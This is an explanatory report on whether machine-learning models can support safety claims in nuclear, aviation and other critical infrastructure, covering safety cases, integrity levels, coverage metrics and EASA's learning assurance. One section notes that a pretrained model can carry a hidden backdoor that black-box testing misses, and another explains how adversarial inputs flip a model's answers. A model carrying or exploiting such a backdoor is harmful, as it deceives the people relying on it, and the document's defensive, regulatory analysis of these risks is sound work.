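# Assessing machine-learning capabilities for safety claims in critical infrastructure

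## What a safety claim is and how conventional software earns one

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure endangers life or essential services, such as power stations, electricity grids, water supply, railways, air transport and hospitals. Ordinary software already runs much of it. Operators now want to use machine-learning models for some of this work. The behaviour of these models comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. Anyone who proposes using them has to show that the result will be safe, and long-standing rules set out how to show this for ordinary software.

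A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down in an emergency, which is called a trip. Sensors measure the pressure and temperature of the coolant, and if a reading crosses a set limit, the system releases control rods into the core and the chain reaction stops within seconds. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026), a consensus text from eleven nuclear regulators and their technical advisers, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Here the hazard is a core that overheats. Shutting down in time is a safety function, an action that keeps the hazard from hurting anyone. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how bad it is. No system has zero risk, and *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) counts a system as safe when its risk is below the level that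 society tolerates for that use.

To satisfy a regulator, the operator has to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) for its inspectors, divides the reasoning into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that people can show to be true or false. One example in the guide is that the fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to radioactive release in normal operation and in anticipated faults. The evidence is the facts that support the claim, such as calculations, test results and operating records. The argument is the explanation of why those facts are enough, with its assumptions stated.

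For the trip, a claim might be that the rods are in the core within two seconds of the pressure crossing its limit. Timing tests on a workbench would be evidence. The argument would be the reasoning for why the bench results hold for the installed system, with its longer cables and older sensors. British operators must also use the case to show that they have reduced the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

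ONR warns its inspectors about files full of arguments and evidence that never establish a top-level claim. This mistake is easy to make with a machine-learning model because a test score is usually the first evidence available. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software also wants operators to deal openly with evidence that could negate their claims, including failed tests.

### Capability, reliability and safety

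Suppose a team trains a model to recognise a loss of coolant from sensor readings, and the model correctly identifies 9,950 of 10,000 simulated leaks that were not used to develop it. The team can then make the capability claim that the model recognised 99.5% of simulated leaks under stated conditions. A reliability claim is about how often a component fails at its task in service, for example that the model will miss fewer than one real leak in 100 at this plant, with 95% confidence. A safety claim is about the plant as a whole, in this case that the risk of running it with this model in the protection system is acceptable.

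The 99.5% does not even establish the reliability claim, because the mix of leaks at a plant may differ from the mix in the test. If only 100 of the simulated leaks were slow, and all 50 of the model's misses were among them, the model misses half of all slow leaks. At a plant where nine in ten leaks are slow, the same model would miss about 45% of all leaks.

Better test data would fix that problem but would not settle the safety claim. The model might give the right answer five seconds too late. A broken pressure sensor might leave the model unable to detect a problem and mislead the control-room staff at the same moment. False alarms matter too, because ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the companion guide on software, treats a spurious action by a protection system as an event that can start its own accident sequence. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software points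 out that a claim of the form "unacceptable events of class X will occur less than once in Y hours" implies a second claim, that somebody has identified class X completely. For example, a model could detect coolant leaks perfectly at a plant where nobody had considered a certain electrical fault.

A plant can also be acceptably safe with a mediocre model in it, if an independent trip provides the protection. Safety depends on the role a component has in its environment, and testing the component alone cannot reveal that role.

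### Numbers for functions, levels for software

Engineers usually measure a safety function that acts only when called upon, such as the trip, by its probability of failure on demand. The general international standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, groups these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The bands below come from *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), slides by the 61508 Association.

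| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The right-hand column is one divided by the middle one, and it gives the factor by which the function reduces the frequency of the dangerous event. If a dangerous loss of coolant happens once in ten years and the trip fails one time in 1,000, the plant will have a loss of coolant with no trip about once in 10,000 years. (Functions that work continuously have their own bands, in dangerous failures per hour.) The bands refer to real demands at a real plant, and the slow leaks show how far a test average can be from performance there. The model's 99.5% therefore does not establish a failure probability of 0.005, which would be well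 inside SIL 2.

Aviation uses a much smaller number. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the American regulator's guidance for large aeroplanes, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Its average probability must be on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, this figure comes from a goal of less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and dividing the goal equally among them gives one in a billion for each. The 100 is plainly a round assumption, so the target is also approximate.

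The target applies to a failure condition of the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control, and not to any program that contributes to it. Hardware parts wear out more or less at random, so engineers can measure a failure rate for a valve or a relay and combine the rates. Software does not wear out, but a programming fault is present from the first day and causes a failure whenever the triggering input arrives. Engineers call this a systematic failure, and only a change to the design removes the fault. The FAA recounts that in 1998 an advisory group raised the concern that methods made for simple systems might not cover complex, software-heavy ones. The FAA's answer is development assurance, a planned set of checks that raises confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors.

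Conventional software gets an assurance level instead of a numerical failure rate. DO-178C, the guideline for airborne software, has levels from A, for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophic condition, down to E, for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. The level determines how much checking the developers must do. A Level A program has had the most thorough checking available, but nobody has measured its failure rate as one in a billion hours. Nuclear practice is similar. ONR wants the case for software to rest mainly on such checks, with statistics in support, and an operator who aims for a given SIL applies the techniques that IEC 61508 recommends at that level.

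### The conventional route

The route starts with requirements. Engineers analyse what could go wrong and write down what the system must do about it. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, gives the standard form. Let ψ describe the starting conditions, φ the required result and S the program. S is correct if, whenever it runs with ψ true, it finishes in a state where φ is true. For the trip, ψ might be that the pressure reading has fallen below its limit, and φ that the command to release the rods has gone out within 50 milliseconds. Once φ is precise enough, a tester can decide whether a given output passes. Goodloe calls a requirement of this kind an actionable specification, and the later steps of the route depend on it.

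Developers then refine the requirements into a design and the design into code. At each step they record which requirement each piece serves and which test will check it. With this record, called traceability, they can find requirements that nobody implemented and code that no requirement calls for, which can be just as dangerous.

Developers deliberately keep the code itself simple. ONR discourages recursion (a routine that calls itself) and programs that claim memory as they run, because both prevent tools from analysing the code without running it. It also suggests nesting instructions no more than four levels deep. These rules restrict programmers, but they let a reviewer follow every path and put a bound on the time and memory the program will use.

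The next step is review by people who did not write the material being reviewed. For the most critical class of nuclear system, ONR expects the reviewers to come from a separate department, ideally with its own line of management. It also expects someone to translate the finished machine code back into a readable form and compare it with the specification, in case the compiler, which turns source code into machine code, has introduced an error.

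Developers also base their tests on the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests have exercised, which is called structural coverage. The weakest version requires every line to run at least once, and a stronger one requires every branch to go both ways. Goodloe notes that DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage for the most critical airborne software, which means the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a trip should fire when the pressure is low *and* the reactor is at power, two tests are enough to send the program down both branches. The stricter criterion needs three: one with both conditions true, and one with each of them false in turn. With ten conditions it needs at least eleven tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

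Coverage shows whether the tests ran every part of the program. If some code never ran, either a test is missing or no requirement calls for that code. Even full coverage does not show that the program is right for every value, since a program can be correct for one set of data and wrong for another. Developers therefore add tests at and just beyond the limits of the specification, and repeat all the tests on the installed equipment. For a reactor's most critical safety system, ONR gives twelve months as an example of how long the full system should run on site before active commissioning begins.

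### The two legs of a British nuclear justification

ONR sorts all this evidence into two legs. In the first, production excellence, the operator shows that the supplier followed recognised standards, ran a modern quality-management system and tested every function, from the first specification to the commissioned system. In the second, independent confidence-building, a team with no ties to the supplier thoroughly examines the finished product, preferably with different methods and tools from the supplier's.

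The two legs cover each other's weaknesses. Good production habits make faults unlikely but cannot show that a particular program has none, and an examination of the product may miss a fault that better habits would have prevented. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the supplier cannot just correct them, because the findings also count against the production leg. The operator must review the production process, establish that similar errors have not arisen elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks. A strong leg can reduce what inspectors ask of the other, but both must be sound.

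This work allows the safety case to claim a lower probability of failure. Without a robust justification, ONR limits the claim for a computer-based system to a failure probability of about 0.3 per demand. With the strongest justification that current techniques allow, the limit is 0.0001. Statistical testing can support a claim of 0.0001, but demonstrating it at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 tests without a failure.

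This limit is at the edge of SIL 4, so nearly all of the SIL 4 band is unavailable to any single computer-based system, however well made. An operator who needs higher reliability has to add a second, different system. Where the most important safety functions need diverse systems and one of those systems uses a computer, ONR expects another to work without one.

Although these rules were not written with neural networks in mind, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software stated in its 2026 revision that its positions still apply to artificial intelligence, including machine learning. An operator who wants to use a learned component in a reactor's safety system would have to give the regulator evidence about the development process, the product and the competence of the staff, as with any other software.

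### How a model is trained and tested

Developers build a learned component from examples. In supervised learning, which according to Goodloe is probably the most common approach in proposals for safety-critical use, each example comes with the right answer, or label. An example might be a stretch of sensor readings, labelled with whether the plant was losing coolant. The developers divide the examples into three sets. On the training set, an algorithm repeatedly compares the model's output with the label and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error. On the validation set, the developers compare versions trained with different settings and keep the best. (Safety engineers use "validation" to mean confirming that a finished product suits its intended use, so the two professions can easily misunderstand each other.) The developers keep the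 test set out of both steps, because a model would look better than it is on examples that had helped to shape it. The 99.5% in the earlier example is a score on the test set, and it indicates performance on inputs that resemble that set. Nobody writes down the rule that separates a leak from a harmless dip in pressure, so engineers following the conventional route have little to trace or review.

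Most of the evidence described so far also assumes that the thing under test will stay the same. A fixed model meets that condition because its developers stop training it before release, so a test result applies to a version they can number, store and reload. Other models keep adjusting their parameters in service as new data come in, so last month's test results describe a model that no longer exists. Goodloe puts reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, in this group, although developers can also run it in a simulator and freeze the result. ONR expects operators to modify safety software only off line, under agreed procedures, and to test the modified version on equipment identical to the installed system. A developer can retrain a fixed model and take the new version through that procedure, but a model that learns in service changes without going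 through it.

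## The view that learned components cannot yet match conventional software

The most sceptical view of learned components is that engineers cannot yet justify them to the standard of conventional safety software, however carefully they build them. The fullest recent case for this view is *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework*, which the London consultancy Adelard completed for ONR in March 2026. Adelard judges it "currently infeasible" for an AI component to reach the reliability of conventional software, whether measured in failures per demand or per year, because the expected behaviour is difficult to define and testing has limits. It calls these obstacles effectively insurmountable with today's technology for all but the simplest applications.

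The verdict covers models that stop learning before they enter service. Adelard is even more pessimistic about models that keep learning in service, because the operator would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. The verdict is a consultant's advice to a regulator, not a rule, and it is based on an argument about how the technology works rather than on measured failure rates.

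Adelard also states its verdict in two ways. It says in one place that AI components cannot *achieve* the reliability of conventional software, and in its conclusions that nobody can *show* that they do. These claims differ because a model might fail only once in 100,000 demands without anyone being able to prove it. Adelard's arguments support the weaker claim, that nobody can show this reliability. That claim is enough for a safety case, since an inspector cannot credit reliability that nobody has demonstrated.

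### Examples in place of a specification

Conventional assurance assumes a specification that covers every input. Engineers can write one for a low-pressure trip, but they tend to use machine learning where they cannot. Goodloe asks what the specification of a hummingbird would be. A developer can collect many gigabytes of labelled photographs, but nobody can write down the condition a picture must meet to show a hummingbird and not some other bird.

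The written requirement therefore remains as general as "identify the people in this image", and the training data supply the detail. Adelard thinks this is hard to avoid. If engineers had a rule that gave the right output for every input, they could probably program it instead of using AI.

The data may also contain unintended patterns. In one of Adelard's examples, developers train a model to find anomalies in X-ray images, and most of the positive examples come from one hospital, whose name appears in the picture. The model may learn to recognise the name. This would be consistent with the training data, where the name separates most of the positives from the negatives. The usual test would not expose the mistake, since the test set often comes from the same collection.

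*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have specified. The gap widens as the environment gets more complicated and as the system takes over decisions that people used to make. In a 2018 accident in such an environment, recounted by the National Academies, an autonomous Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. The car's perception system kept switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", which delayed the braking. A list of object labels does not settle which label applies to a person pushing a bicycle, though a human driver knows what to do.

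Testing is also slow without a specification. A computer can decide whether a trip signal was correct, but a person has to label each test image or judge each output, which limits how many tests a team can run. Hazard analysis becomes harder too, because engineers who cannot define correct behaviour cannot list every way of departing from it. Adelard's partial remedy is to write requirements that state the range of inputs and the acceptable level of performance. For a model that looks for structural defects in photographs, the requirement might set a higher detection rate for large defects than for small ones. Engineers can test a model against such a requirement, but it allows the model to be wrong some of the time.

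### No path from a requirement to a parameter

Most of the difficult cases involve neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed formula called an activation function. The output goes to the neurons in the next layer. Goodloe mentions networks with thousands of neurons in more than a hundred layers.

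Reviewers cannot trace a requirement through a network as they can through conventional code. In a network that recognises coolant leaks, the same weights contribute to the response to a slow leak, a fast leak and an ordinary change of power, so no particular weight implements the requirement about slow leaks. A reviewer could read every weight and still not notice that the network fails to implement a requirement or does something no requirement calls for. Adelard considers it often meaningless to attribute a wrong output to a specific part of the model, so it avoids the word "fault" and uses "error" for any behaviour that departs from the design intent.

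This weakens both legs of a British nuclear justification. Production excellence works because people can find the mistakes of each development stage during the next, but a learned component has nothing readable to review between the training data and the finished weights. Adelard also finds little settled good practice for developers to follow, and expects any good practice that experts write down now to go out of date quickly.

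On the independent leg, the team can do little with the trained model except feed it inputs and look at the outputs, which engineers call black-box testing. Many developers start from a model that another company has trained, and they may know little about its training data. Adelard warns that such a model can contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under particular circumstances. Black-box testing will find a backdoor only if a tester happens to create those circumstances.

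### Behaviour between two tested inputs

Testers of conventional software cannot try every input either, so they test at the limits and infer the rest. Suppose a program should trip whenever the pressure is below 100 bar. If it trips at 99.9 and does not trip at 100.1, a tester who has read the code and seen a single comparison knows that it will also trip at 60. The two tests justify this conclusion only because the tester knows how the program works.

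Someone testing a neural network lacks that knowledge. According to Adelard, the boundaries may be too complex to test thoroughly or impossible to identify, and AI algorithms have shown defects far from any expected boundary. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), an earlier survey Adelard carried out for the regulator, illustrates the problem with two defects that lie between test cases, so robust testing misses both.

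Only the smallest input spaces can be tested exhaustively. A pressure reading stored in 12 bits has 4,096 possible values, and a computer can try them all. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, a number with 1,889 digits. Almost all of these are noise that no camera would ever record, but the meaningful pictures are still far too many to test, and nobody can say exactly what separates them from the noise.

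Some models also output a confidence figure. Adelard advises operators not to rely on these figures in service, because there is little evidence of how they correspond to the probability of a correct answer. The figures may therefore fail to flag doubtful cases.

### Small changes that flip the answer

Researchers have found that very slight changes to an input a model handles correctly can make it produce a different answer. An input changed this way on purpose is called an adversarial input. The National Academies describe work from 2018 in which researchers placed stickers on stop signs and caused a model to classify them as speed limit signs. Other researchers caused models to misdiagnose medical scans by altering the scans in ways that radiologists could not see.

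Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.005, which is half a per cent of the range from black to white, raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative ones. Every change then increases the sum, by a total of 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about 0.05. An attacker who has the model can calculate which way to change each pixel, but a tester who adds random noise to the images is unlikely to find the same combination.

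Goodloe gives a common definition of resistance to such changes. Let N(x) be the label that network N assigns to input x, and let ‖x − x₀‖ be the distance between two inputs. The network is δ-locally robust at x₀ if

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ implies N(x) = N(x₀), for every x.

In words, no change smaller than δ alters the label. Goodloe notes that this is one of the few properties of a perception model that engineers can state precisely enough to check, which helps explain why so many researchers study it. The property is modest, though, because it concerns only inputs near one given input, and a network that gives all of them the same wrong label still satisfies it. Goodloe also cites strong evidence that a classifier can be accurate or robust against such attacks, but not both. If that holds generally, a developer who makes a model harder to fool will have to accept more ordinary mistakes.

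The threat of deliberate attack depends on who can reach the inputs, and a plant operator could fairly object that nobody can put stickers on the sensors inside a reactor. However, adversarial inputs also show that a correct answer on one input does not guarantee a correct answer on a very similar one. Real measurements contain small disturbances even without an attacker. The National Academies give the example of ultrasound scans, where an inexperienced operator can introduce enough noise to affect a model's predictions.

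### Repair by retraining

When testers find a fault in a conventional program, a programmer changes a few lines, works out which other parts depend on them, and retests those parts. The developer of a learned component has to change the data or the training method and retrain the model, which can alter any of the weights. Adelard considers the effect infeasible to predict for all but the simplest models. Even presenting the same training examples in a different order can significantly change the result.

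The leak detector from the previous section missed 50 of 10,000 simulated leaks, all of them slow. If the developers add more slow leaks to the training data, the new version might miss only 10 slow leaks but also 15 fast ones that the old version caught. The score would rise from 99.5% to 99.75%, but the plant would have a new weakness that the developers would discover only if they compared the two versions leak by leak.

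Developers of conventional software can expect a program to improve as they remove its faults one by one, but Adelard considers it effectively impossible to remove all errors from an AI component, because each correction is likely to introduce others. A test set used to guide repeated corrections is also no longer independent of the model.

### What code coverage misses

Structural coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have exercised, offers little reassurance about a neural network because a single input runs all of the code. For each layer, the code multiplies a table of weights by a list of inputs, adds up the products and applies the activation function. A network with a million weights can use the same few dozen lines as a network with a hundred.

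A neural network can satisfy even modified condition/decision coverage, the strict criterion for the most critical airborne software, with a single test case. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) points out that one test is enough if the activation function is a smooth curve such as the arctangent, because the neurons then contain no branches. A tester could replace all the trained weights with random numbers and still get full coverage from the same test, although the network would no longer recognise anything. Coverage shows whether tests have exercised the logic that programmers wrote, but most of a neural network's logic is in its weights.

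Many networks use a different activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Each neuron then contains a branch, and one could require the tests to cover every combination of branches. A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of neurons switched on and off, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. The 2017 paper calls the criterion intractable here because the number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) likewise describes full coverage as trivial for one kind of activation function and intractable for the other.

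### Neuron coverage and its successors

Researchers have tried to find a measure between these extremes. In 2017, "DeepXplore", a paper on a method for testing neural networks, proposed neuron coverage, which is the percentage of neurons whose output rises above a set threshold for at least one test input.

High neuron coverage turned out to be easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that for LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, two test inputs could reach 100% coverage in certain cases, because most inputs activate all the neurons. It also reports that unusual behaviour could still turn up after coverage had reached 100%. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which 25 random inputs came close to full coverage, a figure that critics of neuron coverage often repeat. However, according to *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using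 Dataset Characterization* (2019), the experimenters assigned small random values to neurons that an image had not activated, so the images did not produce the coverage by themselves.

Other researchers made the criterion more demanding. DeepGauge divides each neuron's range of outputs in training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must show that each neuron in one layer can independently affect each neuron in the next. The paper argues that this criterion is hard to satisfy by accident but still feasible to compute. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) still considered structural criteria the more likely ones to enter certification procedures.

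The 2018 paper on projection coverage raises a basic objection to the analogy. A condition in an ordinary program, such as "the reactor is at power", describes a situation the designer had in mind. A neuron usually has no such meaning, so switching it on and off does not test any requirement.

The experimental results are also discouraging. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage scores for many subsets of test data with the number of faults each subset revealed. One score, based on how far the test inputs lie from the training data, had no statistically significant correlation with faults in any of the datasets and models. The paper concluded that coverage metrics are not a good indicator of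 fault detection.

Yuan and colleagues accepted much of this criticism and proposed a new measure, Neural Coverage (NLC), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021). NLC has no threshold. It measures how widely each layer's outputs spread and how they vary together. They reported that it tracks the diversity and fault-revealing capacity of a test set better than earlier measures.

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) showed that the coverage score NLC can fall when testers add tests. Suppose two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5, and coverage drops with it. Yuan and colleagues had suggested updating the score only when it rises, but then the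 order of the tests matters. The final score is 62.5 if the ±5 tests run first and 100 if the ±10 tests do. In experiments, Kim and colleagues found that the order could lower the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could still guide tools that generate test inputs automatically. They also argue that a test set of only adversarial inputs may reveal many failures while leaving most ordinary inputs untested, so researchers should not expect any of these coverage measures to rise with fault-finding. This somewhat weakens the negative correlation studies as evidence against coverage. But it does not help a developer who wants to use coverage in a safety case, because none of these measures can reveal a missing test or an unwanted function the way structural coverage of conventional code does.

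### Systematic failures treated as random

A fixed network gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so its failures are systematic in principle, like those of any program. Adelard considers it essentially impossible to work out systematically which inputs cause these failures, so it finds it more practical to treat them as random and describe how often they happen. The randomness lies in which inputs the plant will supply and in what engineers do not know about the model.

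This simplification leaves out whether failures are independent. A worn relay and a neural network might both fail once in 100 demands. If two such relays fail independently, both will fail on the same demand about once in 10,000, but two copies of the same network will fail on exactly the same inputs, so the pair still fails once in 100. Developers can train the second copy on different data or in a different order, but Adelard warns that the effect of such variations is unpredictable and that both copies will share any mistake in the requirements or the labels.

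The failures can also come in clusters, which an average failure rate hides. If a network misses a slow leak, it will miss the next one that produces the same readings. Engineers usually analyze random failures by tracing the failure of each part to its effect on the whole system. They cannot do much of this analysis with a learned component, because they often cannot trace how a faulty sensor reading will affect the network's output.

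Statistical tests of conventional software make the same simplification, but they only supplement the engineering checks. Much of the evidence from those checks is missing for a learned component, so assessors must rely far more on statistics, which may also be unavailable. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems within the UK* (2026), a companion report for ONR, leaves frequency of failure out of its risk table because it may be hard to determine. For example, it would be very difficult to estimate how often a model will fail on inputs unlike its training data. The table instead grades a component by the consequences of a failure and by whether anyone could detect it.

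### What conventional methods still deliver

Developers can still apply conventional methods to the code that runs a trained neural network, called the inference code. The network's weights and activation functions define exactly what this code must compute, so the code has a complete specification even if the task does not. Reviewers can trace each line to the mathematical description, and testers can compare the installed program's outputs with the original model's, allowing for small rounding differences.

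Adelard notes that static analysis, which examines code without running it, can still prove the absence of run-time errors. These errors include producing a number too large for the computer to store and writing outside the memory set aside for a table. The proof is useful because such an error could stop a protection system when it is needed.

A simple network is also easy to fit within limits on time and memory. A network with 100 inputs, two layers of 50 neurons and one output performs 100 × 50 + 50 × 50 + 50 × 1 = 7,550 multiplications for every input, whatever the readings are. The program needs no recursion and can reserve all its memory at the start. Engineers can therefore put a firm upper limit on its running time, if the processor is itself predictable. In this respect a network can be easier to assure than a conventional program full of loops whose length depends on the data. (A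 language model that writes answers of varying length does not have this advantage unless the developers cap the length.)

Version control also works for networks with little change if developers record the training data, the training program and its settings along with the weights. All these methods give good evidence that the computer runs the network correctly, but no evidence that the network's answers are right. A program without bugs can still run a model that misses half of all slow leaks.

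### How far the verdict reaches

Adelard accepts that its verdict concerns the component, while a safety claim concerns the whole plant. It expects operators to show that the system can tolerate the AI component's errors, or detect them and recover in time, for instance with a runtime monitor that triggers a safe fallback. Operators still need some evidence about the model, because a component that is nearly always wrong would bring no benefit to weigh against its risks.

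Much of the argument also does not apply to very simple models. A decision tree, for example, is a learned model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree with three sensor readings as inputs and twenty possible end points amounts to twenty rules that an engineer can read, trace and correct one at a time. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a 2021 safety argument for a simple learned function as convincing and comprehensive, because the relevant properties of the model and its environment could be established with high certainty. Engineers still disagree about whether a convincing argument is possible for complex functions, such as detecting obstacles with a car's cameras.

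Goodloe would instead distinguish tasks that have a precise specification from those that don't. One of his examples is ACAS Xu, a system that warns of aircraft collisions and recommends manoeuvres. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can specify what a learned version should do and test it against that specification. Goodloe thinks assurance is achievable for such tasks, even if the model is a neural network. This addresses the missing specification, but the weights remain just as hard to trace.

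Learned models could be useful even for tasks that engineers can specify completely and could probably program, although Adelard's remark about specifications seems to suggest otherwise. Goodloe mentions that a learned fuel management system might need far less computing power than a conventional one. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. A grid operator can quickly check that a proposed schedule of power stations meets demand and overloads no line, but finding the cheapest schedule is hard. A learned model could propose the schedule, and a conventional program could reject any that breaks the limits.

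British law requires nuclear operators to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Adelard accepts that the benefits of an AI component may sometimes outweigh the risks it introduces, provided the remaining risk is tolerable. For example, a robot might take over a task that exposes workers to radiation, if its failures have negligible consequences and recovering from them is no more dangerous than doing the task by hand. A model might also check an operator's decisions and raise an alert when its output differs, leaving the final decision to the operator. AI is harder to justify if a conventional system can already do the job reliably, because the AI adds uncertainty for a small gain.

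In the route map, Adelard proposes introducing AI in order of difficulty. Operators would start with uses that pose minimal safety risk, such as predicting when parts need maintenance. They could then move to functions whose failures the rest of the system can contain, such as a learned trip with a conventional backup. The next step would be functions that are hard to monitor but whose failures are tolerable because the plant has a safe state to fall back on. Safety-critical components would come last, and operators would have to justify them with an ALARP argument and use them under tight restrictions.

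An ALARP argument must weigh a component's benefits against its risks, so the operator needs to estimate how often the component will fail. Adelard considers this failure rate hard to determine. A rough estimate is enough for the early groups, where the consequences of failure are small or the rest of the system contains them, but it may not be enough for safety-critical components. Adelard expects that operators may have to choose models that people can understand over models that perform better, and acknowledges that the restrictions could become so strict that the AI no longer offers any advantage over a conventional component.

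## The view that a disciplined development process can support the claim

Regulators accept the most critical aircraft software without a measured failure rate, largely because its developers followed a demanding process. People who hold the second view argue that a process designed for training could support accepting a learned component in the same way. Errors in conventional software come from human mistakes, such as a missing requirement or a badly written line of code, and each stage of the process has a check for such mistakes. Many errors in learned components also come from human mistakes. Developers leave conditions out of the training data, label images wrongly, let test examples leak into training, or damage a model when they convert it for a smaller computer. Checks for these mistakes should make them rarer too.

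Aviation has taken this idea furthest, under the name learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, describes it as conventional development assurance adapted to data. The three engineers work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they would have to follow the process themselves. They accept the sceptics' objections about traceability and code coverage.

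The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines learning assurance as the planned, systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. These requirements include robustness and generalisation, which means performing well on inputs that were not in the training data. Aviation Today (2021) quotes EASA as saying that the main challenge is to guarantee that training on sampled data carries over to unseen data in operation.

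### Learning assurance step by step

One of the use cases in EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning is a system that uses a camera to guide landings. Suppose a company wants to build such a system, with a model that finds the runway in each image.

The company first describes the operating domain, the conditions in which the model must work. It might list four bands of visibility, three times of day, three runway surfaces, three ranges of approach angle and three kinds of weather, which give 324 combinations. The list partly replaces the missing specification because it states where the model must work, but it does not define a runway. The company also takes performance requirements from the aircraft's safety assessment, such as the largest acceptable error in the runway's position.

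The next step is to write requirements for the data. If the company wants 300 images for each combination, it needs 97,200. A camera taking 30 images a second would supply 300 in ten seconds of one landing, but they would be nearly identical, so a good requirement would count separate landings. Developers must also set requirements for completeness, accuracy and correct labels, then verify the data against them. A reviewer could notice at this stage that every snowy picture came from the same airport. The model might otherwise learn to recognise that airport's buildings, as the X-ray model in Adelard's example learned a hospital's name.

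The company then divides the data into independent training, validation and test sets. All the images from one landing should go into the same set, or the test would include near-copies of training images. Before training starts, the developers write down the type of model, the training method and the measures they will use to choose between versions. EASA calls this learning management. During training they record the data, settings and software behind each version, so that an auditor can trace a given model back to the data it came from. This traceability applies only to the model as a whole.

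Developers then verify the trained model on independent data that reflect operational conditions, and test it with small disturbances and unusual situations. Under EASA objective LM-04, they should also provide "quantifiable generalization bounds", which are mathematical limits on how much worse the model could do on new data.

The model has run on powerful computers on the ground, and the computer in the aircraft may store each weight less precisely. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the new computer allows only 256 values, rounding can change each weight by up to about 0.004. Thousands of such changes could move the estimated position of the runway. The developers therefore have to document the conversion, show that it has not degraded the model's behaviour, and verify the installed version. If they later change the hardware, they must work out which earlier evidence still applies.

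The last step is an independent check of the data and the learning process, like the independent reviews in conventional development. Engineers draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and tests going up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for data and training, so EASA calls the result W-shaped.

These steps address some of the sceptics' objections better than others. Reviewers can inspect images, labels and training records, so they have more to review than the finished model. But they can only look for misleading patterns they think of, and the developers still have to test whether good data produced a good model.

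### AI levels and EASA's proposed rules

EASA also classifies systems by how much authority they have. The descriptions of the four main levels below come from a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators, and the sublevels come from an account in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

| Level | Role of the AI | Sublevels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | None |
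| 1 | Assists a person | 1A: general assistance; 1B: help with decisions |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | 2A: cooperation; 2B: collaboration |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | 3A: a person can override it; 3B: nobody can |

These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which depend on the consequences of a failure. A Level 1 system can still be dangerous if pilots rely on its advice during a landing. EASA uses both scales to decide how much evidence to ask for.

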